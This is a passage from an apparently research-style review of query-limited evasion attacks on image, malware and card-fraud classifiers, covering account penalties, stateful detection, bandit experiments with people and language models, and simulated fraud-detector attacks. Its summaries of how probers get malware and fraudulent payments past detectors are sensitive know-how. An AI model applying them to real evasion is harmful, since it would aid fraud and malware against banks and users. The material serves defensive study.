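RayS does much better. The modified version stops measuring once its queries have shown that a new direction is clearly better than the old one, often before any rejection. On ImageNet, this reduces flagged queries by a factor of 2.4 but increases unflagged queries by a factor of 3.4. Compared with the original, a version that takes large steps first and then small ones reduces flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and unflagged queries by 8%.

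Applying these ratios to the medians gives a rough weighted total for each attack. Each query counts as 1, and each rejection adds an extra amount that differs by column.

| Attack on ImageNet | Flagged | Unflagged | Extra price 10 | Extra price 1,000 | Extra price 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RayS (l∞) | 244 | 84 | 2,800 | 244,000 | 2.4 million |
| RayS, small steps | 103 | 287 | 1,400 | 103,000 | 1.0 million |
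| RayS, large then small steps | 138 | 77 | 1,600 | 138,000 | 1.4 million |
| HopSkipJump (l2) | 953 | 799 | 11,300 | 955,000 | 9.5 million |
| HopSkipJump, modified | 611 | 1.13 million | 1.14 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

The modified HopSkipJump is better for the attacker than the original only if each rejection carries an extra penalty equivalent to more than about 3,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a realistic penalty from the published rules of social media platforms. Facebook restricted users from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in a single album. They conclude that a rejection is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary query. In that range, the modified RayS is worth using, but the modified HopSkipJump may not be.

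They also prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, estimating a slope from stepped measurements instead of comparisons reduces the growth rate of flagged queries by a factor of d². For an ImageNet image, d² is over 20 billion. The measured reduction for HopSkipJump was less than twofold, so the proof is a very poor predictor of the reduction in attacks of practical length.

The most realistic test used a commercial detector of sexual images and 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. The detector accepts only ordinary image files, which rules out changes smaller than 1/255 of a pixel's range and so makes fine measurement impossible. RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to bring the median change down to 32/255, which is visible. The modified version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If an account lasted for seven rejections,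 RayS would use up 25 accounts and the modified version 12. If it lasted for only three, they would use up 58 and 27.

### Searching with malware files

A small change to a malware file can stop it from working, whereas a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) assume a prober who can alter a file only at random, can test privately whether the altered file still does harm, and sees only whether the detector accepts or rejects it.

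Their method, EvadeHC, turns these yes-or-no results into a graded score, much as image attacks turn labels into distances. It counts how many random alterations it takes for a file to stop working and how many for the detector to accept it. For one typical file the counts were 42 and 60, so the malware had stopped working by the time the detector accepted it. EvadeHC keeps the altered versions that the detector accepts earliest relative to when they stop working, and continues the search from those.

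Dang and colleagues tested EvadeHC with 500 malicious PDF files against two research detectors, PDFRATE and Hidost, and for each one eventually found a version of every file that evaded it. A random search limited to one detector query per sequence of alterations needed an average of about 1,050 queries against PDFRATE and 1,550 against Hidost. EvadeHC typically needed between a quarter and half as many, so most evasions still took hundreds of queries.

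These figures depend heavily on the detector's threshold. Dang and colleagues made both detectors stricter and limited each search to 2,500 detector queries. EvadeHC's success rate fell to 62% against Hidost and 35% against PDFRATE, compared with 8% and 5% for random search. The stricter PDFRATE threshold was 0.35 instead of 0.5. PDFRATE's developers had reported that any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave nearly the same accuracy on ordinary files. If that holds in deployment, a small change in threshold can give a defender a lot of protection with little effect on honest users.

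An earlier attack that could see the detectors' scores did worse than EvadeHC in these experiments, with success rates of 50% and 26%. Dang and colleagues suspect EvadeHC did better because it also uses the private tests of whether a file still works. Others had proposed hiding scores from the prober as a defence, but this would not have protected against EvadeHC, which does not need them.

*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) explicitly treats the search as a bandit problem. Each arm is one kind of edit to a Windows program and the content it uses. Thompson sampling chooses the arms. After each acceptance, the system removes unnecessary edits and credits only the rest, usually one or two. Content that worked becomes a new arm, so the list of arms grows during the run.

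A prober can learn little from a single file before the first acceptance, and then it is finished with that file. MAB-Malware benefits from learning because it carries its record from one file to the next. Song and colleagues tested it on 5,000 files, allowing about 60 attempts per file. It evaded MalConv, a neural network that reads raw files, with 97.7% of the files and EMBER, a model based on decision trees, with 74.4%. Random choice among the same edits did much worse, and a tree search using them barely improved on random choice.

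Learning helped less against commercial antivirus products. Song and colleagues tested 1,000 files against the static scanners of three products, which examine a file without running it, and evaded each scanner with between 32% and 48% of the files. Thompson sampling improved the evasion rate by 8% to 9% over random choice against two of the products. Against the third, it made faster progress early on but ended up almost level with random choice. Most of the success against these products therefore came from having suitable edits to choose from.

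The number of attempts also understates the number of queries. The published algorithm queries the detector again to find out which edits were necessary, and it does not count these queries against its limit, even though the detector rejects some of them. Song and colleagues report the share of files that passed but do not calculate regret, so their results do not test whether regret grows logarithmically.

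### Thompson sampling against UCB1

Song and colleagues chose Thompson sampling over UCB1 because a commercial scanner can take seconds or even minutes to return a result, and they argue that UCB1 would keep choosing the same arm while waiting for it. This agrees with the theory of delayed feedback, but their experiments do not include UCB1.

Spencer, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Malware in the Wild*, compared Thompson sampling with UCB1, using the MAB-Malware software against MalConv. Over 4,500 iterations, Thompson sampling produced evading versions of almost twice as many files as UCB1. They conclude that a prober needs some exploration to test every kind of edit adequately.

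That explanation does not fit UCB1. Spencer and colleagues describe UCB1 as a simple algorithm that takes the actions with the highest rewards, which leaves out the exploration bonus that defines it. If their software worked that way, they tested something close to the greedy rule, and the result is not evidence about UCB1. If it ran the standard algorithm, the more likely problem is too much exploration. In the earlier ten-variant example, UCB1 would get roughly 140 acceptances, compared with about 220 at Thompson sampling's long-run rate. A gap of that size can arise without any delay, and a growing list of arms would probably widen it, because UCB1 has to try every new arm at least once.

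Practical details also make delay an unlikely cause. Spencer and colleagues do not mention it, and they ran their own copy of MalConv instead of waiting for a commercial scanner. For a bandit algorithm, delay means the number of choices it makes before an answer arrives, so a prober who waits for each result before trying again has no delay, however slow the scanner is. The problem that Song and colleagues describe arises only if the prober starts new attempts while earlier ones are pending.

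The evidence for the difference is weak. Spencer and colleagues could process at most 100 files with this software, and they report one result for each algorithm, with no repeated runs or error margins. A twofold ratio could mean 20 files against 10, a difference of about two standard errors, or 60 against 30, a difference of more than four. This calculation also assumes that the files are independent, but each algorithm carries what it learns from one file to the next. One lucky acceptance early in a run could raise the success rate on many later files, so only repeated runs can show how much of the difference is due to chance.

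The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Thompson sampling beats UCB1 against malware detectors, and no evidence that delay is the reason. A better experiment would run both algorithms many times with the same initial arms, both with immediate answers and with answers delayed by a fixed number of attempts.

### Recognising a search

All of these attacks submit many similar inputs. Dang and colleagues suggest that a detector could store earlier queries and look for groups of near-copies. Stateful detection works this way and can catch a prober even if the filter accepts every query.

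Blacklight, one such defence for image classifiers, computes a set of short codes called hashes from each submitted image. Nearly identical images share many hashes, while unrelated images share few or none. Blacklight raises an alarm when the number of matches passes a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 25 for ImageNet, following its official settings. Storing and comparing hashes takes much less computing than comparing every new image with every old one. Probers have weakened stateful detection by adapting to it, and Liu and colleagues report a detection rate of 0% for a version of their attack designed to get past Blacklight.

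The usefulness of a detection rate also depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a prober, and the defence catches every prober but also flags one honest account in 1,000. The defence would flag about ten honest customers for every prober, so the defender could not simply close every flagged account. The problem may be worse for payments than for photographs, because a customer whose payment fails often tries again with almost the same details.

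Stateful detection and penalties for rejections push a prober in opposite directions. An attack that avoids rejections by moving in small steps submits long runs of nearly identical images, over a million for the modified HopSkipJump. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stealth ignores defences that monitor sequences of queries. Against a filter that uses both defences, the attack that incurs the least penalty may be one that relies on prior knowledge and makes few queries of any kind.

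### Accounts, retraining and hidden inputs

No prober had an account closed in these experiments. Dang and colleagues describe a mail provider that blacklists a sender after a limited number of probes, but the only limit they tested was 2,500 queries, which they applied to the stricter detectors. Liu and colleagues report the total number of queries but not how many the classifier rejected. Their results for budgets of five or ten queries are still relevant to short-lived accounts, because the number of rejections can't exceed the number of queries.

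The classifiers also stayed the same throughout the experiments, whereas antivirus companies retrain on the files they receive. Song and colleagues kept their altered files off VirusTotal, a public scanning service, partly because many companies train on files submitted there. Their evasion rates therefore measure what passes a scanner on the day of the test. They don't measure how long an accepted variant keeps working, which matters just as much to a malware author who plans to reuse it.

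A filter is often only one of several defences. Song and colleagues altered 30 ransomware programs to get past the static scanners and then ran them. Two of the three products blocked the programs once they started. The third let all 30 encrypt files while it was offline, but detected all of them when connected to its online service.

These probers controlled everything the classifier saw, which is the biggest difference from probing a fraud filter. The image or file was the whole input, so they could submit any intermediate version and get a consistent answer. A fraud filter may also use the customer's history, the device and recent activity on other accounts. The same payment can then pass from one account and fail from another, and the prober cannot tell which input made the difference. Even a little of this inconsistency disrupts a search by halving, because one wrong answer can send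 the rest of the search into the wrong half. If hidden inputs changed 5% of the answers at random, all ten answers in a search would be right only about 60% of the time.

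## Experiments with people and language models that learn from few outcomes

The programs that attacked image and malware classifiers recorded every answer and could send hundreds or thousands of queries. A person who tests a fraud filter by hand may get only a few dozen answers before running out of accounts, and has to use those to decide what to try next. Psychologists study such choices with bandit tasks, usually with two to four options, and researchers have more recently given the same tasks to language models.

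### Directed and random exploration

People could explore like either standard algorithm, UCB1 or Thompson sampling. In directed exploration, they favour the option they know less about, as UCB1 does with its bonus. In random exploration, their choices become less predictable when they are less certain, as in Thompson sampling. The two kinds of exploration are hard to tell apart in ordinary play, because people choose good options more often and so know more about them.

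Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, avoided this problem by choosing the first four plays of each game for their participants. Each of 31 students played 320 short games with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. The four chosen plays showed the student either two results from each machine, or one from one machine and three from the other. The student then had either one free choice or six, and knew how many.

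New information is no use when only one choice is left. When six were left, participants favoured the machine they had seen less of, choosing it half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Of the 30 participants in the analysis, 25 favoured the less familiar machine more strongly with six choices left than with one, and 28 chose more randomly.

UCB1 would explore far more than the participants did. After four plays, with the 100-point scale converted to rewards between 0 and 1, its bonus is about 0.70 larger for the machine played once than for the other. It would therefore pick the less familiar machine even if that machine's average were 69 points lower. Wilson and colleagues worked out the best possible play for their task, which uses a somewhat smaller bonus than the participants' and no noise. The participants came much closer to this strategy than UCB1 would, although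 UCB1 does not rely on payouts varying as little as they did here.

*Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes random exploration as surprisingly effective, and close to optimal if a player adjusts the amount of noise well, so noise is not necessarily a mistake. Random exploration also needs much less calculation than an exact bonus.

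Gershman reported in 2018 that a mixture of directed and random exploration described people's choices better than either alone. *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, a follow-up by Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras the same year, indicates how much each contributes. In their experiment, 116 people played 30 games of ten choices between two machines, each labeled to show whether its reward was fixed or varied. A model that used only the difference in estimated value had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.245. Adding directed exploration raised it to 0.317, and adding random exploration as well raised it to 0.332. Both effects were statistically clear, but the estimated values accounted for most of the fit.

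Participants chose the better machine 73% of the time. The experiment's payout distributions imply that a player who tried each machine once and then stayed with the one that had paid more would have been correct about 84% of the time. This greedy rule fails badly over long runs, but it would have beaten the average participant in a run of ten.

### Pass or fail

These tasks are easier than probing a filter, because points give much more information than an acceptance or rejection. In Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras's task, trying each machine once is enough to rank the two correctly about 93% of the time. Suppose instead that a prober compares a variant that passes a filter 30% of the time with one that passes 5% of the time. After one try of each, both have usually failed, and a prober who guesses when they tie picks the better variant only 62.5% of the time.

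The "win-stay, lose-shift" rule, which repeats whatever passed and changes after a rejection, works badly against a strict filter. In the ten-variant example, the best variant passes only 30% of the time and the other nine pass 5% of the time, so a prober following this rule keeps abandoning the best variant. Another approach is to pick variants at random until one passes and then use only that one. The table compares the average results over 50 attempts. The UCB1 figure is a rough estimate that ignores random variation.

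| Prober's rule | Acceptances in 50 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Choose at random each time | 3.8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4.1 |
| UCB1 | 4.3 |
| Keep the first variant that passes | 6.5 |
| Know the best variant in advance | 15 |

The stubborn rule does best among the rules a prober can use without prior knowledge, even though most probers who follow it settle on a poor variant. UCB1 has barely begun to favour the best variant after 50 attempts, and it overtakes the stubborn rule only in much longer runs. It eventually does so because the stubborn prober's average acceptance rate never rises above 15%.

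People tend to repeat their choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 31 people who played 300 rounds with four machines in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. They estimated that participants treated the machine they had just played as if it were worth about 5 points more, when the machines' long-run average was 50. If all four machines otherwise looked equally good, the average participant would repeat the last choice about 45% of the time instead of 25%. This bonus applies whether the last result was good or bad, so it measures habit as much as learning from success.

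The payouts in this experiment drifted. Apart from random movements, a machine's advantage over the long-run average halved about every 42 rounds, so old results gradually became less useful. People had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a rule that mostly exploits but sometimes chooses at random. The standard versions of these algorithms assume fixed rewards, so a version that forgets old results might have done better. Still, the result suggests that a person probing a changing filter could outperform the standard algorithms.

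### Participants who play the attacker

Slot machine tasks also don't require people to think up their own attempts. In *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) asked 105 people recruited online to play a phisher, someone who sends deceptive emails to obtain personal information. Each participant started from one of ten real examples and wrote eight emails in turn, receiving feedback in points after each. They also reported which of 14 persuasion strategies they had used. Afterwards, 340 other people helped a fictional office manager sort her inbox, which mixed these emails with harmless ones. Five of them judged each phishing email that had been edited by at least a minimum amount.

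Participants who spread their efforts over more strategies wrote less persuasive emails. An increase of one standard deviation in exploration was associated with a drop of about 0.32 standard deviations in persuasiveness. Exploration and two measures of creativity together explained 11% of the variation between participants.

The experiment can't show that successful attackers find something that works and stay with it, because the feedback contained no information about which strategies worked. The recipients judged the emails only after all the attackers had finished. The "success" that an attacker saw was a single prize of 2,000 points, awarded by a random draw whose odds improved with each attempt, provided the attacker had changed at least 50 characters. Participants who persisted with good strategies must have had some other reason for choosing them, such as their own experience of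 email.

The measure of exploration is also ambiguous. Rajivan and Gonzalez counted how often each participant used each strategy and treated equal counts as a sign of exploration. Someone who used all 14 strategies in every email would count as an extreme explorer without ever changing approach. The weaker results of "explorers" may be partly due to combining too many strategies in one email.

The experiment is more informative about motivation. Participants who won the prize early made more changes to their later emails than those who won it late, even though the prize was a matter of luck. Their emails were not detectably more persuasive, and how much participants edited in total had little relation to persuasiveness. The example a participant started from did affect persuasiveness. An early accidental acceptance may therefore keep a prober working without making the prober any better,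 while a good starting point helps from the first attempt.

### Language models as bandit players

Early results for language models were poor. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. In the main task, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the task and listed the earlier choices and results, and the model picked the next button.

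With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy rule. In over 60% of 20 runs, each with 500 choices, it never chose the best button again after the early rounds. Other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way and kept choosing all the buttons about equally often.

Only one combination explored reliably. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, gave each button's average instead of the list of results, and asked the model to reason before answering. Across 200 choices, it earned rewards comparable to Thompson sampling's. The same combination failed without the averages. Part of the difficulty seems to have been summarizing the results, which a few lines of ordinary code can do.

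Models that reason at length before answering have since done better. Zhang and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same tasks as human participants. One was Gershman's 2018 task, in which 45 people played 20 games of ten choices between two machines with fixed average payouts. Models without reasoning chose more randomly than people and mostly showed less directed exploration. With reasoning switched on, they behaved more like people. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini showed more directed exploration and less randomness than people.

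The task with four machines whose payouts drifted was harder for the models. Even with reasoning, they explored uncertain machines much less than people did, and several models without reasoning actively avoided those machines. Reasoning still lowered the models' regret considerably, in some cases to about the human level. Zhang and colleagues ran each model only 15 times on this task, and these models are no longer among the strongest.

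More recent work suggests that the remaining weaknesses depend on the model and the kind of task. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports earlier findings that training on examples and help from an explicit algorithm both improve exploration in bandit tasks. It also cites a 2025 study of more open-ended exploration, where most models did worse than people, partly because they decided too early. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while one with 14 billion did about as well as one with 32 billion.

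The main finding of *Semantic Bandits* is that the names of the options bias a model's exploration. This is an error in a pure bandit task, where the names carry no information about the rewards. A prober's variants, however, have meaningful descriptions, and a model trained on text about fraud filters may guess correctly which are more likely to pass. In the ten-variant example, a correct initial guess is worth more than anything a prober can learn in 50 attempts. But if the model guesses wrong and holds on to its guess despite the rejections, it wastes attempts.

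These experiments test whether a model can explore unaided. A model that can run code does not need to, because it can propose variants and let a bandit algorithm choose between them. Poor results on bandit tasks are therefore weak evidence that a prober with a language model would learn slowly.

### From the laboratory to a real prober

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Wilson and colleagues gave course credit, and a participant playing a phisher in Rajivan and Gonzalez's experiment could earn at most about $5. Higher stakes could make a prober explore more cautiously or record results more thoroughly, but the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

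People explore more when they expect more chances to use what they learn, and this is the finding most likely to apply to probing a classifier. A prober with many accounts therefore has another reason to experiment, besides being able to lose some of them. But Wilson and colleagues told participants exactly how many choices remained, while a prober has to guess when an account will close.

A single answer matters less to a prober with more experience. Under the belief rule used in Thompson sampling, a newcomer with no information expects an acceptance rate of 50%, which falls to 33% after one rejection. A prober who has seen 10 acceptances in 100 attempts expects a rate of 10.8%, and one more rejection lowers it only to 10.7%. Laboratory participants start almost every game as newcomers, so they probably react more strongly to a single failure than an experienced prober would. An experienced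 prober is less easily misled by a run of bad luck but slower to notice that the filter has changed.

Sharing results makes a much larger difference. Suppose each of 20 people tries all ten variants in the example once. Working alone, each has a 19% chance of seeing the best variant pass and all the others fail. If they pool their results, the best variant has the most acceptances 91% of the time. They don't need to be good learners, because counting acceptances is enough. The experiments described here didn't let participants pool what they learned, so their results apply more to a lone beginner than to organised fraud.

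Pooling results also gives each member a reason to test less, because members learn as much from others' rejections as from their own, without bearing the loss. A group that cannot make its members share the losses may therefore explore less than its size suggests.

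## Simulated attacks on fraud detectors

A fraudster with a stolen card controls much less of the detector's input than the attackers in the image and malware experiments did. Researchers have simulated two main kinds of fraudster under this limit. One starts without data and learns from accepted and rejected payments. The other studies transaction records beforehand and does not use the detector's decisions.

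### FRAUD-RLA

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of a card payment into three groups. The prober chooses some, such as the amount, and knows but cannot change others, such as details of the card. The rest are hidden from the prober, such as the history of earlier transactions with the same card or at the same payment terminal.

In each round, the simulation supplies the fixed and hidden features of a new payment. The prober sees only the fixed features and chooses values for the controllable ones. The detector then accepts the payment, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. As in a bandit problem, the goal is to get as many acceptances as possible over the whole run.

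The prober learns with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It draws the controllable values from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards draws that the detector accepts, limiting the size of each update. Because each attempt stands alone, this is in effect a bandit problem with a continuous range of arms, and Lunghi and colleagues suggest trying bandit algorithms in future work.

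The detector combines a machine learning model with a rule, and a payment passes only if both accept it. The model is either a neural network or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The rule rejects any payment with a feature in the most extreme 10% of the training values.

Lunghi and colleagues used three sources of data. The first is a synthetic generator that simulates customers paying at terminals. The second is a public collection of about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013. Its publishers had replaced most of the original features with mathematical combinations of them. The third is a set of artificial classification problems at three levels of difficulty.

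The comparison attack, Mimicry, fits a statistical distribution to genuine payments and draws the values the attacker can control from it, without using the detector's responses. Lunghi and colleagues tried four types of distribution, each fitted to either 1,000 records or the whole training set, and compared FRAUD-RLA with whichever version did best in each setting.

### Learning curves

The table shows the share of attempts on the synthetic generator that passed. The figures for the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts are cumulative averages, so they include all the early failures. The column for attempts 1,001 to 4,000, derived from those figures by subtraction, is a better guide to what the prober had learned.

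| Model | Hidden features | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Attempts 1,001–4,000 | Best imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 88% | 86% |
| Random forest | Customer | 32% | 57% | 74% | 80% | 66% |
| Random forest | Terminal | 12% | 28% | 53% | 61% | 57% |
| Random forest | Customer and terminal | 24% | 25% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
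| Neural network | Customer and terminal | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 33% |

When the prober could control every feature, it learned to beat the random forest, but slowly. Only about 45 of its first 300 attempts passed, while an imitator would have had about 258 acceptances. The prober's regret, measured against imitation, was about 490 acceptances after 1,000 attempts and changed little over the next 3,000.

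This is also the least realistic setting, because a prober who controls every feature can set the cardholder's usual spending and the terminal's past activity. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that fraudsters generally can't do this. The rows where both histories are hidden are the closest to fraud with a stolen card, and the two models give opposite results in those rows.

### Hidden features and the choice of model

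Thousands of accept-or-reject answers hardly helped the prober against the random forest when both histories were hidden. All the imitation methods also had success rates between 23% and 26%, so the choice of controllable values seems to have mattered little. Most outcomes were apparently determined by the histories, which the prober could neither see nor change.

The prober may have had low regret and still failed most of the time, because no available arm was much better than the others. Or better values may have existed that the algorithm did not find. Lunghi and colleagues used the same settings in all tests without tuning them, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what the attack can do.

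The neural network had the same information and accepted 97% of the attempts, so it must accept some controllable values almost regardless of the customer's and the terminal's history. The prober found these values quickly. It had 240 of its first 300 attempts accepted, which is what a prober would get if about the first 80 attempts passed at the imitator's rate of 33% and the rest passed at 98%.

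Ordinary tests did not show this difference. On the generator's test data, the forest caught 82% of frauds and the network 81%, and 95% of each model's alarms were correct. A bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either one.

The same contrast is sharper on the artificial problems. On the easiest one, both models classified nearly all ordinary cases correctly. When the prober controlled only a quarter of the features, the forest accepted between 1% and 3% of 4,000 attempts, while the network accepted 96%.

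A random forest does not always give this protection. On the hardest artificial problem, where it classified only 74% of ordinary cases correctly, it accepted 61% of the attempts under the same limits. On the real payments it accepted 64% to 69%, while the network accepted 96%. The real payments are weak evidence about hidden features, because Lunghi and colleagues had to choose those features at random. The published features are also mixtures, so a controllable one may contain part of the information in a hidden one.

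Hidden features protect a detector only to the extent that its decisions depend on them. Lunghi and colleagues are studying a defence that applies this idea by training the classifier to prioritise features the attacker can't control or see.

### Cards, retraining and balanced data

Lunghi and colleagues say that fraudsters' methods may stop working after the detector is updated, but the detector in these experiments never changed, and their algorithm has no step that retrains it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a similar gap in the wider literature, where most attacks target static systems even though many applications, including bank fraud detection, process a continuous stream of data.

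Rejections also did not use up the prober's cards. In the formal description, a rejection blocks both the payment and the card, but in the algorithm the next round brings new card features, as if the prober had up to 4,000 cards. If each rejection had used up one card, the first 1,000 attempts would have taken about 630 cards against the fully controllable random forest and about 70 against the neural network with both histories hidden, with most of those 70 lost in the first 300 attempts. A prober with 20 cards would probably have run out before learning much in either case.

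Earlier frauds also left no trace in the simulated histories, because each round drew a new set. In a real payment system, hundreds of similar frauds could change the records of the cards and terminals involved, and the detector could react to those changes. Lunghi and colleagues also leave out delayed answers, limits on payment frequency, and features that are categories instead of numbers. They state that the attack is not ready for use against a real system.

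The balanced data probably bias the results in the other direction. Lunghi and colleagues gave every dataset equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, arguing that this does not directly affect their attack, but it does affect how strict the detector is. The random forest's test results on the generator imply that it rejects about 4% of genuine payments. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would reject about 50 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. A bank would probably make such a detector more lenient, which would let more fraud through.

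Imitation is a tough baseline for FRAUD-RLA because it uses genuine records that FRAUD-RLA lacks, and because Lunghi and colleagues picked its best version in each setting. It succeeded 86% of the time against the fully controllable random forest without learning during the attack. But it can't adapt if genuine-looking values fail, as they usually did against the neural network when both histories were hidden.

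### Imitating the customer

In studies of BankSealer, the attacker starts with far more information. BankSealer ranks bank transfers by how suspicious they look, and analysts inspect the top of the list. Carminati, Caron and colleagues (2015) report a detection rate of up to 98%, and a leading Italian bank adopted a version of the system.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) tests a fraud detector against an attacker who knows how it works and has the victim's transaction history. The attacker builds an approximate copy of the victim's profile and uses it to plan transfers that the detector should rank as less suspicious. All the planning happens beforehand, so the attacker needs no answers from the bank.

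The attack increased the number of ranked transfers that analysts had to inspect to catch fraud. For customers with enough history, inspecting the top 1% of transfers caught 90% to 98% of simulated frauds with stolen credentials, but only about 20% of the imitation frauds. Inspecting the top 5%, or about 3,000 transfers, caught all the imitation frauds. When the test included customers with little history, the top 1% contained only 5% to 8% of the imitation frauds, and analysts had to inspect about 8,000 transfers to find them all.

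These numbers apply when the attacker submits about 100 frauds. The bank's analysts can handle between 1% and 5% of transfers, so whether such an attack succeeds depends partly on staffing. The attacker also needs a lot of information. Carminati and colleagues note that malware could recover much of a victim's history, but that estimating the system's settings would be much harder.

### Testing on a surrogate

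*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a later study by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, simulates an attacker who doesn't know the detector's design. The attacker has an old set of transactions from the same bank and one month of each victim's history. The attacker trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the bank's detector, and submits only the frauds that the surrogate accepts. In the main tests, the surrogate was a random forest that rejected between 30% and 50% of the planned frauds.

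The attack targeted six detectors trained on bank data from October 2014 to January 2015 and took place in the February data. The bank's records contained no labelled fraud, so the researchers trained and tested the detectors on simulated frauds designed with banking experts. For each detector, the table shows how many of these ordinary frauds it missed and how it performed against the surrogate attack. The ranges cover three strategies, in which the attacker planned 5 to 20 frauds per victim.

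| Target | Ordinary frauds missed | Surrogate-tested frauds missed | Attacks detected, per victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 88% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

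The random forest's miss rate was about 15 times as high for surrogate-tested frauds as for ordinary ones. BankSealer, however, already missed most ordinary frauds, and Carminati and colleagues had kept the settings chosen for it by the bank's analysts while tuning the other detectors to the data. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate gave the attacker any advantage.

An attack can be detected even when most of its transactions pass. With the strategy of 20 planned frauds, about 12 per victim passed the surrogate, and 63% of those also passed the random forest. The forest still detected 93% of the attacks, because it only had to flag one fraud in each. If each transaction had passed independently, the chance of all 12 passing would have been about 0.4%. In fact, 7% of attacks went undetected, which suggests that some victims' accounts were much easier to defraud than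 others.

Knowing more about the detector made little difference unless attackers had an exact copy of it. Against the random forest, attackers with the old data got 60% to 63% of their frauds through. Those with the detector's own training data got 57% to 59% through, and those who knew how it computed its features got 52% to 65% through. Attackers with an exact copy could choose to submit only frauds that were certain to pass, so their success rate was 100% against every target.

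Fooling the surrogate alone is much weaker evidence that an attack will fool the real detector. In a separate test, Carminati and colleagues used gradient-based methods from image research and let the attacker change computed features directly, which a real customer can't do. With one of these methods, 99.3% of the altered frauds fooled a neural network, but only 16.1% also fooled a random forest trained on the same data.

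### A production system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three attacks from image research, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, to a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications, treating those labelled risky as frauds. The adapted attacks kept the values realistic and changed only fields that an applicant could edit. The team then tested a detector that was already in use.

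Without changes, all three attacks failed completely. They stopped as soon as the model's risk score fell below 0.5, but the model rejected any application scoring above 0.192. After Cartella and colleagues corrected the threshold, all three attacks succeeded with every application. The attacks could query the model freely during the search, and one also used the model's scores. Cartella and colleagues do not report how many queries the attacks needed, so the 100% success rate does not show how fast they were.

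The researchers used a surrogate to prepare 44 altered frauds for the production system, whose purpose they did not disclose. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transactions, but automatically accepted only 6 of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.

If each attempt independently had a 13.6% chance of being accepted, a prober would need about seven attempts on average to get a first acceptance. If the account closed at the third rejection, the prober would have a 36% chance of getting at least one acceptance before then. Both figures assume that further attempts would succeed as often as these 44, which is uncertain because Cartella and colleagues don't describe how they selected them.

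The production result is much lower than the 60% to 100% achieved by frauds tested on a surrogate against most of the simulated bank detectors. The attacks and data differed, so the gap has no single explanation. One likely reason is that the simulated bank's old and new data came from the same institution, which makes a surrogate more accurate. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may underestimate real detectors, since banks have more data and can retrain regularly.

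### Prior data and feedback

FRAUD-RLA gives the cleanest comparison of prior data and feedback, because the imitator had only data and the learner had only accept-or-reject answers. With every feature controllable, the imitator passed the random forest 85% of the time after seeing 1,000 genuine payments. The learner succeeded in 46% of its attempts between the 301st and the 1,000th, so 1,000 records helped more than several hundred answers. With both histories hidden, answers helped far more than records against the neural network, but neither helped much against the random forest.

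Genuine records help a prober avoid early failures, which matters most when there are few cards. Feedback can reveal weaknesses in a particular detector that those records don't show. A prober with both records and feedback might start at the imitator's success rate and improve from there, but Lunghi and colleagues did not test this combination.

The other studies can't separate the two effects. Cartella and colleagues reported success rates of 100% with free queries and 13.6% without them, but against different systems. In the surrogate experiments, the attackers never changed their plans in response to the bank's decisions, so the results show the effect of preparation, not how quickly a prober learns during an attack.

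### When accepted frauds become training data

Retraining can also make a detector more lenient, because an accepted fraud that the bank treats as genuine enters the training data. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated attackers who exploit this. The attackers test candidate frauds on a surrogate model, submit those it accepts, and can gradually steal larger amounts as the detector adapts to the accepted frauds.

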